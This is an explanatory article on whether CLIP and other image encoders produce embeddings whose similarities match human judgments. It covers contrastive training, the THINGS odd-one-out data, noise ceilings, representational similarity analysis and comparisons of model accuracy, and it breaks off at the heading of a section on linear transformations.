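# Do CLIP's Image Embeddings Match Human Judgments of Similarity?

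## How can an image encoder be compared with human judgments of similarity?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network for pictures and text that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, each paired with a piece of text from the internet. One half of the network, the image encoder, can run alone and turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Software that relies on the encoder treats two pictures as similar if their embeddings are nearly the same. Most people would group a lizard with a cat before they grouped it with a leaf. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether CLIP's embeddings match human judgments like this one, usually by comparing CLIP with networks that learned from category labels. The unadjusted embeddings often agree with people no better than those of some ordinary classifiers,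 but a fairly simple mathematical adjustment brings them close to the best score any model could reach.

To compare an image encoder with human judgments, researchers take a set of photographs, collect people's ratings of how alike they are, compute how close their embeddings are, and check whether the two patterns match. The pattern across all pairs in the set is the similarity structure of the person or the model. Researchers compare similarities because a person's mental representation of an image can't be read directly, and the individual numbers in an embedding have no counterpart in the mind. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) bases its method on the principle that any set of similarities over pairs of items implies some representation of those items. Many earlier studies compared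 networks with brain recordings, but Peterson and colleagues preferred behaviour because similarity judgments contain detail that activity in the visual cortex does not predict.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. A linear layer at the end of each encoder projects its vector into a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million picture-caption pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

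Each training step draws a batch of 32,768 pairs. The encoders process all of them, the program scales every vector to length 1, and it then takes the dot product of every picture with every caption in the batch. That makes over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$, $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $N$ for the size of the batch. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

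$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for picture $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption $i$. The loss is called "contrastive" because it approaches 0, and both probabilities approach 1, as each picture moves towards its own caption and away from the others.

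The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in dot product affects the probabilities CLIP assigns to captions. Suppose the right caption's dot product is 0.1 higher than a wrong one's. At $\tau = 0.07$, the initial value Radford and colleagues used, the right caption is about four times as probable as the wrong one. At $\tau = 0.01$, it is about 22,000 times as probable. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters, but $\tau$ can't go below 0.01 because the designers capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100.

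This formula compares pictures only with captions, not with each other. Two photographs of spaniels end up near each other only because each has to lie near its own caption and the captions are similar. The human experiments measure similarity between pictures, which CLIP's training produces only as a by-product.

Several later models follow the same plan. Google's ALIGN applies it to noisier captions. SigLIP, also from Google, changes the loss. It replaces the softmax, the formula above that divides one probability among all the captions, with a sigmoid, which scores each picture-caption combination as a separate yes-or-no question (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*). CLIP, ALIGN and SigLIP are all image-text contrastive encoders.

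To compare such a model with people, researchers set the text encoder aside and keep the image encoder frozen, meaning that its weights don't change after training. They give the encoder a photograph without any caption, label or prompt, and it produces an image embedding, which is 1,152 numbers long in the large version of SigLIP that Muttenthaler and colleagues used. Language therefore affects the embedding only through the weights learned in training.

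### Training on labels and training on pictures alone

Studies usually compare CLIP with a classifier, a network trained on human-labeled pictures to name a picture's category. Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet. The full collection has 14 million images in 22,000 categories, and labeling it took more than 25,000 workers, according to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement. The commonly used subset has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories.

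A classifier's last hidden layer gives a vector $z$ for the picture, and every class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ of its own. Leaving out a constant for each class, the probability of class $c$ and the cross-entropy loss for one picture are

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z}}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{correct class})$$

A classifier's loss is much like the first half of CLIP's loss, with class vectors in place of caption vectors. But a classifier's class vectors are free parameters, and nothing ties the one for "tabby" to the one for "Siamese cat". CLIP computes all its caption vectors with a single text encoder, so captions with related wording tend to have related vectors. This could make CLIP's image embeddings match human judgments of similarity better than a classifier's do, but that has to be measured.

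Self-supervised image models learn from pictures without labels or captions. SimCLR, one of the best known, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. Its loss is contrastive, like CLIP's, and trains the model to place the embeddings of the two copies close together and far from those of other photographs' copies. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) sets out this loss alongside those of classifiers and CLIP. A masked autoencoder instead hides patches of the picture, predicts the missing pixels from the rest, and takes the squared error as its loss. DINOv2, a more recent model from Meta, trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network.

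### What the losses leave open

None of these losses uses human similarity judgments, and each can reach a low value with many different arrangements of the same pictures. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) make this point first for classifiers in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. To sort ImageNet into 1,000 classes, a network must make each class linearly separable from the others, but the classes "could be arranged in any fashion". The loss gives the network no direct reason to place tabby cats nearer to other breeds of cat than to raccoons.

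Suppose we swap two clusters in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, so that raccoons sit where Siamese cats were and vice versa, and swap their class vectors too. Every picture still gets the right label with the same probability as before, so the loss doesn't change if each class has equally many pictures. But the similarity structure is now different, because tabbies have raccoons as neighbours instead of Siamese cats.

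Contrastive losses push unrelated items apart, but Muttenthaler and colleagues note that once a cluster is far enough from everything else, its exact position has almost no effect on the loss. This is because the loss divides dot products by a small temperature, $\tau$, before exponentiating them. If a picture of a lizard has a dot product of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.00 with a caption about a teapot, and $\tau = 0.01$, then the teapot caption's term in the denominator is $e^{-30}$ times the lizard caption's, or about one part in ten trillion. Lowering the teapot caption's dot product to −0.20 shrinks a term that was already negligible. Once training has separated lizards from teapots, it therefore puts hardly any pressure on whether lizards should be further from teapots than from leaves.

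Coarse-grained similarity is similarity between members of different broad categories, such as a lizard and a teapot. Fine-grained similarity is similarity between members of the same category, such as two lizards. By this reasoning, a contrastive encoder should have the most room to differ from human judgments on coarse-grained similarity.

ImageNet classifiers roughly cluster their classes into larger groups that are not in their training labels, and their similarity structures resemble human ones to a degree. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this is probably because related classes often look alike and networks have built-in tendencies to map similar inputs to similar outputs. If so, the classifiers' similarity structures should differ from human ones when things look alike but are unrelated in meaning, such as an animal and the plants whose colour and texture it shares.

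### How researchers ask people

Psychologists have three main ways of collecting similarity judgments on photographs, and most of the results on CLIP come from four datasets.

The largest set of human similarity judgments comes from the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The photographs come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects, and the task uses one photograph per object. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) first reported these judgments in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, showed them the photographs without labels or captions, and discarded nearly 9% of the triplets because the workers had answered too fast, followed a fixed pattern or left blanks.

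The third picture provides context that can change which two objects people judge most similar. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato shown with milk and a table goes with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine instead. With a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because of their colour or with the rock because a person can throw both. Over many random triplets, each object appears in many such contexts, so the combined judgments reflect something like its average similarity to everything else.

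*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for most later comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues prefer this task to numerical ratings because participants don't have to agree on what "6 out of 10" means or put a number on how similar things seem. They used the first THINGS release, which contains 1.46 million judgments from 5,301 workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged it to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people.

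The 1,854 objects in THINGS form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and even the larger release covers less than half a percent of them, so researchers who want a complete table of human similarities have to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues gave every object a vector of non-negative numbers and fitted the vectors so that their dot products predicted people's choices. The vectors can then be used to estimate the similarity of any pair, including pairs that no participant saw together. To check the method, they picked 48 objects, one from each of 48 common categories, and collected answers to all 17,296 triplets among them. They then refitted the vectors without any triplet that contained two of the 48, and the predicted similarities still correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. This is strong evidence that the table captures broad differences between kinds of things, but weaker evidence that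 it captures fine-grained similarity, because the 48 objects had so little in common.

Pairwise rating is the older and more direct method. Peterson and colleagues assembled six sets of 120 photographs, five of a single category each (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables) and one mixed set called "various". They collected ten ratings for each of the 7,140 possible pairs within each set, on a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). In total, over 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings. The five single-category sets test finer distinctions than a random THINGS triplet usually does.

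In the third task, people arrange pictures on a screen, placing less similar pictures farther apart. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics underlying perceived similarity for real-world objects* (Cichy, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2019) used 118 ImageNet photographs, each of a different everyday object on a natural background. Twenty participants dragged the pictures around a circular arena with a mouse and were told only to put similar objects close together. Other groups arranged the same pictures by shape, function, colour or background alone. Two dimensions cannot represent all the ways 118 objects differ, so after the first arrangement the program showed smaller subsets, often of pictures placed close together, and the participant spread those out again. An algorithm then rescaled the partial arrangements to match one another and averaged them into one table of distances per person. King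 and colleagues (2019) collected arrangements from 20 people for sets of 144 pictures, each with three pictures from each of 48 categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues use one of these sets in their comparisons with CLIP.

*What does perceived similarity measure?*, which compares eight similarity tasks, reports that little is known about how such tasks relate. Researchers nevertheless often treat the three tasks as interchangeable measures of one thing.

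### From embeddings to a score

On the model's side the standard measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths. In the sections that follow, raw similarity means the cosine similarity between embeddings as the model outputs them, with nothing fitted to human data.

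An example with invented numbers shows how raw similarity can disagree with human judgment. Suppose an encoder describes each picture by three features: how animate the object is, how leafy and green its texture is, and how strongly the scene suggests a living room. The lizard is (1, 2, 0), the cat is (1, 0, 2) and the leaf is (0, 2, 0). The lizard and the leaf share the green texture, so their dot product is 4. Dividing by their lengths, $\sqrt{5}$ and 2, gives a cosine of 0.89. The lizard and the cat share only animacy, and their cosine is 1/5, or 0.20. The cat and the leaf share no features, so their cosine is 0. The lizard and the leaf are therefore the closest pair, which makes the cat the odd one out, whereas a person would normally choose the leaf.

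The invented example is based on an ordinary ImageNet classifier that Muttenthaler, Greff and their co-workers examined. It placed pictures of lizards close to some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background. In the example, the first feature contains the information a person would use to separate the two animals from the leaf, but texture and scene outweigh it. A linear transformation that changed the weights could reverse the answer.

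Odd-one-out accuracy applies the same rule to many triplets. For each triplet, the researcher computes the three cosines, finds the pair with the highest, and takes the remaining picture as the model's answer. The accuracy is the share of triplets in which the person also rejected that picture. Guessing gives 33.3%. Some papers use dot products instead of cosines. In the lizard example, the dot products (4, 1 and 0) give the same order, but Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that cosines nearly always do as well or better when nothing has been fitted.

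The score also depends on which layer supplies the vector. For image-text contrastive encoders such as CLIP, Muttenthaler and colleagues in 2022 used the embedding in the space shared by images and captions. For self-supervised models, they used the layer just before the small extra network that such models use only during training. For ImageNet classifiers, they tried both the last hidden layer and the class scores and reported whichever agreed better with people. Reporting the better of two layers slightly favors the classifiers over CLIP, which was tested on only one, and this could matter when their scores are close.

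No model can score 100%, because people disagree about which object is the odd one out. They mostly agree on a triplet such as cat, dog and candelabra, but less on knife, table and candelabra. If 40% of participants reject the table and the rest split evenly between the other two, the best fixed answer is right 40% of the time. The average of this best possible rate over many triplets is the noise ceiling. To estimate it, Zheng and colleagues gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets, kept the 614 that still had at least 20 answers after quality control, and averaged the share of the majority answer, which gave 67.3%. Muttenthaler and colleagues report 67.22% ± 1.04 points for the first THINGS release in their 2022 paper and 66.67% in their 2024 paper. Hebart and colleagues estimated it at between 67.67% and 68.91%. Because the ceiling is uncertain by a couple of points, a model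 that scores one point below it may have no room to improve.

Given this ceiling, an accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing and the best that any model could do. The ceiling reflects how much people agree with one another, not how consistent each person is. When Hebart and colleagues showed participants a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, the second answer matched the first 86% of the time. They treat this as an upper bound on individual consistency because the interval was short, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people rather than carelessness.

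Ratings and arrangements produce a table of similarities instead of a list of choices. Researchers usually compare this table with a model using representational similarity analysis, or RSA. They build a second table from the model's embeddings for the same pictures, take each pair once (6,903 pairs for Cichy's 118 pictures, 10,296 for King's 144), and correlate the two sets of values. Muttenthaler and colleagues fill the model's table with Pearson correlations between embeddings, which are cosines taken after subtracting each vector's mean, and compare the tables by Spearman's rank correlation. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the pairs, so people's distances on a screen and a network's cosines can be on different scales. Peterson and colleagues instead reported the share of variance explained, which is a squared correlation. A correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.36, so one kind of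 figure should be converted before it is compared with the other.

RSA and odd-one-out accuracy can give different verdicts on the same embeddings. Suppose people rate the similarity of lizard and cat at 6, lizard and leaf at 2, and cat and leaf at 1, while an encoder ranks lizard and leaf first, lizard and cat second, and cat and leaf last. The encoder picks cat as the odd one out where people pick leaf, so it scores zero on the triplet, yet its rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.5. RSA can also miss differences in how well models match human judgments within a group. Takahashi and colleagues describe two hypothetical models. The first separates animals from vehicles but barely distinguishes the members of each group, and the second also puts the animals in a human-like order among themselves. Both can correlate with the human ratings about equally well, because the large differences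 between the groups dominate the calculation.

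## Do CLIP's unaltered embeddings agree with people better than a classifier's?

CLIP's unaltered embeddings only sometimes agree with people better than a classifier's do. With nothing fitted to human data, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP picks the same odd one out as a person in 52.78% of THINGS triplets, compared with 52.09% for VGG-16, a 2014 classifier trained on ImageNet labels alone. The larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP recognizes objects far better than either, but its raw similarities match people's choices in only 46.71% of triplets.

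The table below compares these models with several others. ResNet and VGG are convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over a picture. ViT stands for Vision Transformer, a design that cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, and the letters B, L and G mark increasing sizes. The "share of range" column places each accuracy between guessing and the noise ceiling:

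$$\text{share of range} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 33.33}{67.22 - 33.33}$$

For CLIP ViT-L/14 this gives 13.38 / 33.89, or 39%.

| Model | Training data | THINGS | Share of range | Cichy | King | Peterson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 400 million captioned pictures | 52.78% | 57% | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.364 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million captioned pictures | 46.71% | 39% | 0.363 | 0.355 | 0.260 |
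| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | about 2 billion captioned pictures | 47.50% | 42% | 0.395 | 0.292 | 0.314 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | captioned web pictures | 43.20% | 29% | 0.277 | 0.332 | 0.386 |
| SigLIP So400m | captioned web pictures | 44.24% | 32% | 0.226 | 0.267 | – |
| ViT-G/14 classifier | 3 billion labeled pictures | 53.94% | 61% | – | – | – |
| VGG-16 classifier | ImageNet | 52.09% | 55% | – | – | – |
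| ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet | 51.02% | 52% | – | – | – |
| ViT-B classifier | ImageNet | 34.92% | 5% | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | pictures alone | 51.24% | 53% | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.479 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | ImageNet pictures, no labels | 47.28% | 41% | – | – | – |

The last three columns are rank correlations with people's arrangements and ratings. The CLIP rows come from the 2023 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues. The SigLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-B rows come from the group's 2024 paper, and the Peterson figures in those rows cover only the mixed set of 120 photographs. The other rows come from the group's 2022 paper.

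### Which classifier?

The strongest and weakest models on THINGS are both classifiers. ViT-G/14, which Google trained on three billion pictures in about 30,000 categories, covers 61% of the range, while the ViT-B trained on ImageNet covers 5%. Skill at recognizing objects explains almost none of this spread. Across the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested in 2022, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and raw odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classifies only 57% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but it agreed with people on 50.47% of triplets. CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies 84% correctly with a linear classifier on top, but it agrees with people less often than AlexNet.

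Design doesn't explain the spread either, at least among convolutional networks. Networks of very different depth and structure scored about the same when trained with the same loss. The loss had more effect. Two ResNet-50 classifiers trained with different losses scored 45.78% and 52.82%, despite almost equal ImageNet accuracy.

CLIP does better when compared with classifiers of similar design. CLIP's ResNet-50 beats the ordinary ResNet-50 classifier by 1.8 points. SigLIP's ViT-B beats the ViT-B classifier by 8.3 points, and CLIP ViT-L/14 beats a ViT-L classifier from the 2022 paper (37.03%) by 9.7. But these classifiers were trained only on the smaller ImageNet, while the image-text encoders were trained on at least hundreds of times as many images. A ViT-B classifier trained on the full ImageNet reached 44.62%, slightly above SigLIP's ViT-B. The better of the two ResNet-50 classifiers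 above, at 52.82%, ties with CLIP's ResNet-50.

CLIP's raw embeddings tend to agree with people better than those of a similar network trained on ImageNet in the usual way, but they don't agree better than those of the best classifiers. A claim that CLIP is "more human-like than a classifier" on raw similarity should therefore name the classifier, since the result depends on which one is used.

DINOv2 was trained on images alone, yet it scores close to CLIP's ResNet-50 on THINGS and well above every SigLIP and ViT-based CLIP model in the table on all four datasets. Captions therefore aren't necessary for an encoder's raw embeddings to match human judgments well.

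### More accurate image-text models agree less

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested ten image-text models, eight of them versions of CLIP trained on the same data, and found that the unaltered embeddings of models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less with people. This negative correlation appeared on THINGS and on the Cichy and King arrangements. The two versions of CLIP in the table show the pattern. ViT-L/14 is more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50 (84% versus 73%), but it is 6 points worse on THINGS, and its correlation with the Cichy arrangements is 0.363, compared with 0.557 for ResNet-50.

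Ten models are too few to show why. The more accurate versions of CLIP are also larger, and several are transformers, so accuracy, size and design all change together. The two versions share a loss and a training set, so neither the loss nor the training set can explain the difference between them. The larger model still contains the information that people use, since the negative correlation disappears once a linear transformation is fitted. That information seems to have less weight in the larger model's cosines.

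More training data doesn't reliably help either. The version of ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned pictures, beats OpenAI's version by 0.8 points on THINGS. It also does better on the Cichy and Peterson data, but worse on King's.

### What the choice of layer does to the comparison

The 2022 figures for ImageNet classifiers come from whichever of two layers agreed better with people, while CLIP's come from a single layer. For classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy, including VGG-16 and the ResNet-50 in the table, the class scores consistently agreed better with people than the hidden layer did.

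There is a plausible reason for this. Leaving out the constants, a classifier's class scores are $Wz$, where $z$ is the hidden-layer vector and the rows of $W$ are the class vectors. The dot product between two pictures' class scores is therefore

$$(Wz)\cdot(Wz') = z^\top W^\top W z'$$

The matrix $W^\top W$ reweights and mixes the hidden dimensions according to how much they matter for distinguishing ImageNet's categories. Human labels shaped it, though nobody fitted it to similarity judgments. In effect, two pictures count as similar if the network gives high scores to the same categories for both.

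CLIP's closest equivalent to a classifier's class scores would be a list of the dot products between the picture's embedding and those of a thousand captions, such as "a photo of a tabby cat". Comparing the class scores with that list would be fairer than comparing them with CLIP's image embedding, but the list requires the text encoder, so it falls outside a comparison of image embeddings alone.

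The 2024 paper took supervised ViTs' embeddings from the second-to-last layer instead of using their class scores. This probably lowers their results, but it can't explain all of the weakness. In the 2022 paper, two ViT-B classifiers trained on the smaller ImageNet reached only 38.31% and 42.02%, even with the better of two layers. Those classifiers came from different training runs than the 2024 one, so the gap between their scores and its 34.92% doesn't cleanly measure how much using class scores helps.

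### Why a correlation study ranks CLIP first

Takahashi and colleagues reached a more favorable result for CLIP when they used representational similarity analysis to compare 27 networks with the human table for the same THINGS objects. CLIP models correlated with the table at around 0.5, while ImageNet classifiers and self-supervised models such as SimCLR correlated at around 0.4. Models that learned first from pictures alone and then from labels came in between, at about 0.45. The masked autoencoder did worst of the trained networks, at about 0.1. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences between the main groups as small and hard to distinguish. CLIP models share roughly 25% of their variance with the human table, compared with 16% for the classifiers.

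Three differences in method could explain why the ranking changed. One is the choice of models. The classifiers were three ResNets, a large convolutional network called RegNet, and two ViT-B models. The eight CLIP models were ResNet-50s and ViT-Bs. This selection favors CLIP because it leaves out VGG, a classifier that did very well in the odd-one-out comparison, and ViT-L/14, a CLIP model whose unaltered embeddings matched human judgments weakly.

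The layer also differed. Takahashi and colleagues took the final latent layer of every network, which denies classifiers the benefit of their class scores.

The choice of measure may matter most. Odd-one-out accuracy counts every triplet equally, and most random triplets contain three largely unrelated objects. Takahashi and colleagues sorted 1,283 of the objects into 20 broad categories such as animals, food and tools. If the categories were equally large, roughly 85% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories. The score therefore depends heavily on the order of low similarities, such as whether a lamp is more like a spoon or a tulip. A Pearson correlation over all pairs depends more on the few pairs that people find very similar, because those lie furthest from the average.

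The two measures can rank a pair of encoders in opposite orders. In an invented example, suppose people rate similarity at 0.90 for dog and cat, 0.20 for lamp and spoon, 0.15 for lamp and tulip, and 0.10 for spoon and tulip. Encoder A gives the same values except that lamp and spoon get 0.10 and spoon and tulip get 0.20. Encoder B differs from people only on dog and cat, which it puts at 0.25. Over the four pairs, A correlates with people at 0.98 and B at 0.84. But only B matches people's choice of the odd one out among lamp, spoon and tulip. That choice is the tulip, because lamp and spoon are the most similar pair, whereas in A spoon and tulip are the most similar, which makes the lamp the odd one out.

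CLIP may resemble encoder A. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a statistical model of human choices to find the triplets that people answer very consistently. Using unaltered embeddings again, ImageNet networks made a substantial number of errors even on these triplets, while image-text models and the ViT-G/14 classifier made almost none. Most of the image-text models' errors must therefore be on triplets with less obvious answers. This supports Takahashi and colleagues' ranking for similarities that people find obvious, and it is consistent with the low overall accuracy.

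However, switching from triplets to correlations doesn't always help CLIP. CLIP's ResNet-50 correlates better with human judgments than DINOv2 does on the Cichy arrangements (0.557 against 0.492), but worse on King's (0.386 against 0.464) and on the Peterson ratings (0.364 against 0.479). These are rank correlations, which give the obvious pairs less influence than Pearson correlations do, and the photographs differ as well. A lead of 0.1 on one dataset is weak evidence that one training method is better in general.

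### Does the contrastive loss explain the weak match?

Engineers who use CLIP to search for similar pictures have their own explanation for its poor image-to-image similarities, which they call intra-modal misalignment. CLIP's loss compares pictures only with captions, so it may leave the distances between pictures badly arranged. *IsoCLIP* (2026) traces this to the linear layers at the end of the two encoders. Let $x$ be a picture's features before the last layer $W_I$, and $y$ a caption's features before the last layer $W_T$. Before the program scales the vectors to length 1, the dot product of picture and caption is

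$$(W_I x)\cdot(W_T y) = x^\top W_I^\top W_T\, y$$

Training adjusts the product $W_I^\top W_T$ directly. The similarity of two pictures, $x$ and $x'$, instead depends on $W_I^\top W_I$:

$$(W_I x)\cdot(W_I x') = x^\top W_I^\top W_I\, x'$$

This second matrix appears in the loss only in the scaling step, which uses the length of each picture's own vector. That step never compares one picture with another, so *IsoCLIP* concludes that such terms do nothing to promote similarity between related pictures.

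It would be easy to infer that the loss leaves the picture-to-picture cosines free to take any value. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that earlier theoretical work explained the problem by "degrees of freedom in the embedding space". The argument looks simple at first. Multiply every picture embedding $u$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every caption embedding $v$ by the transposed inverse, $A^{-\top}$. Then

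$$(Au)\cdot(A^{-\top}v) = u\cdot v$$

so every picture-caption dot product stays the same, while the dot product of two pictures changes from $u\cdot u'$ to $u^\top A^\top A\,u'$.

But CLIP's embeddings must all have length 1, and an arbitrary $A$ would change their lengths. If the training pictures vary enough, the only matrices that keep every length at 1 are rotations and reflections, which leave the cosines between pictures unchanged. Fixing all the picture-caption cosines therefore also fixes the picture-picture cosines, so the lack of a term comparing pictures with each other does not by itself make the distances between pictures arbitrary.

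This objection doesn't rule out a looser version of the explanation, because CLIP's loss barely constrains the cosines between pictures and distant captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggested in 2023 that contrastive training therefore constrains only which items are neighbors. They compared it with t-SNE and UMAP, two methods for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, which show the data's large-scale layout accurately only if they start from a well-chosen arrangement. Similarly, a contrastive encoder might get much of its large-scale layout from its random initial weights. They offered this as one possibility. Another was that captions don't contain enough information about how distant things relate.

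A loss that compares pictures directly with each other does not guarantee a human-like arrangement of embeddings. SimCLR uses such a loss, but its ResNet-50 scores 47.28% on THINGS, 5.5 points below CLIP's. This is some evidence against the explanation that CLIP's problem is the lack of a direct comparison between pictures, though SimCLR had far fewer pictures to learn from, which weakens that evidence.

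*Cross the Gap* (2025) tested the same idea with SLIP, a model that adds SimCLR's loss to CLIP's, and concluded that the added loss reduces intra-modal misalignment. The test was image retrieval, where an encoder has to find other pictures of, for example, the same bird species or car model. Because retrieval depends on close neighbors, an encoder could do it perfectly and still place lizards nearer to leaves than to cats. The result is therefore weak evidence about the large-scale layout that most THINGS triplets test.

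If constraints are only local, agreement with people should be weakest on coarse-grained similarity. In the 2024 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that SigLIP's ViT-B agreed with people less on coarse-grained triplets than on fine-grained ones, but so did the supervised ViTs, which had no contrastive loss. A loosely constrained layout is therefore a problem CLIP shares with classifiers, so it can't be why some classifiers do better.

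The starting weights can't fully explain CLIP's agreement with people either. In Takahashi and colleagues' comparison, CLIP correlated with human judgments better than randomly initialized networks did, so training must have brought the overall arrangement of its embeddings closer to those judgments.

The most informative result comes from a control experiment in the 2024 paper. The researchers took the large SigLIP So400m model, without any adjustment to human data, and grouped its embeddings of ImageNet pictures into clusters. They drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They then trained seven other networks to reproduce SigLIP's relative similarities within each triplet. SigLIP itself scores 44.24% on THINGS, but every one of the seven ended up above that:

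| Network | Before | After copying unadjusted SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B classifier | 34.92% | 47.47% |
| ViT-L classifier | 34.84% | 49.30% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20% | 46.44% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.24% | 49.49% |

This training used no human similarity judgments. The networks kept some of what they had learned before it, which may explain why DINOv2's score stayed high, though it fell by nearly two points. But the ViT-B and ViT-L classifiers started close to chance, so their gains must come largely from SigLIP's clusters and similarities. This suggests that SigLIP's embeddings contain a coarse grouping of objects that is closer to the human one than its raw cosines show, and that training on contrasts between clusters makes that grouping more apparent.

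### Dominant coordinates, centering and whitening

If the grouping is present but the cosine obscures it, a simple correction that uses no human data might reveal it. One possible cause is a few oversized coordinates. *ANSEL Photobot* (2023) describes a robot photographer that used CLIP to pick video frames matching a written description. Two coordinates were much larger than the others in every image embedding. Frames with extreme values on certain coordinates had high cosines with every description, and one such frame had extremely poor quality. After the team set every coordinate with a magnitude above 0.3 to zero and rescaled the embeddings to length 1, the bad frames no longer dominated the results.

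A large coordinate doesn't necessarily harm a comparison between pictures. If it has the value 0.3 in every embedding of length 1, it adds 0.09 to every cosine, so it doesn't change which picture is the odd one out. It harms the comparison only when it varies between pictures for reasons that people ignore, such as blur. The photographs in THINGS are clear pictures of single objects, so this should affect them less than frames from a moving robot.

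Centering is a more general correction. It subtracts the average embedding $m$ of the whole collection from each picture, which is different from the subtraction inside a Pearson correlation, where each vector loses the mean of its own coordinates. For pictures $a$, $b$ and $c$, the centered dot product of the first two is

$$(a-m)\cdot(b-m) = a\cdot b - a\cdot m - b\cdot m + m\cdot m$$

Adding $a\cdot m + b\cdot m + c\cdot m - m\cdot m$ to the scores of all three pairs doesn't change their order, and the score for $a$ and $b$ becomes $a\cdot b + c\cdot m$. Centering therefore makes a picture more likely to be the odd one out the closer it lies to the average picture. This would help if some pictures have high cosines with nearly all the others but people don't see them as similar. Whether it helps on THINGS has to be tested, and published tests of centering CLIP's image embeddings against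 human similarity judgments are hard to find.

Whitening goes further and rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. The closest evidence comes from language models. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared human ratings of 301 words on 28 semantic features with the words' positions in the embedding space. Whitening lowered the average correlation with the ratings. According to the paper, this is because people's judgments on different features overlap and whitening removes that overlap from the embeddings.

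Results on images indirectly support the same conclusion. After Muttenthaler and colleagues trained four image models to follow human-like similarities, the first 5 to 15 principal components (the directions of greatest variance) accounted for a larger share of the total variance. Whitening would instead spread the variance evenly over all directions. If a human-like arrangement concentrates variance in a few broad distinctions, such as animals versus furniture, then whitening CLIP's raw embeddings would probably make them match human judgments less well.

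### Newer encoders

Most of these scores belong to models that are several years old. SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor that combines several training objectives, classifies pictures from a few examples better than SigLIP does. The 2024 paper's comparison with SigLIP 2 covers few-example classification and robustness to unusual pictures, but gives no score for how well the unaltered embeddings match human similarity judgments. Perception Encoder, Meta's 2025 image-text model, is not in any of the comparisons above. Among the older image-text models, those that were better at recognition tended to have unaltered embeddings that matched human judgments less well, so we can't safely assume that either newer model agrees with people more.

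The most recent relevant comparison is indirect. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) split the final representations of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and two supervised ViTs into thousands of features each, then asked people to point to where a given feature would respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for the supervised ViT-B's features, 79.7 for CLIP's and 71.4 for SigLIP's. Across the six models, features were easier to understand when the model's coarse-grained similarities were closer to people's, and performance on standard vision tasks made no difference. Six models are few for a correlation, but the result is no evidence that stronger encoders acquire a human-like arrangement of broad categories on their own.

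## How much human structure does a linear transformation bring out?

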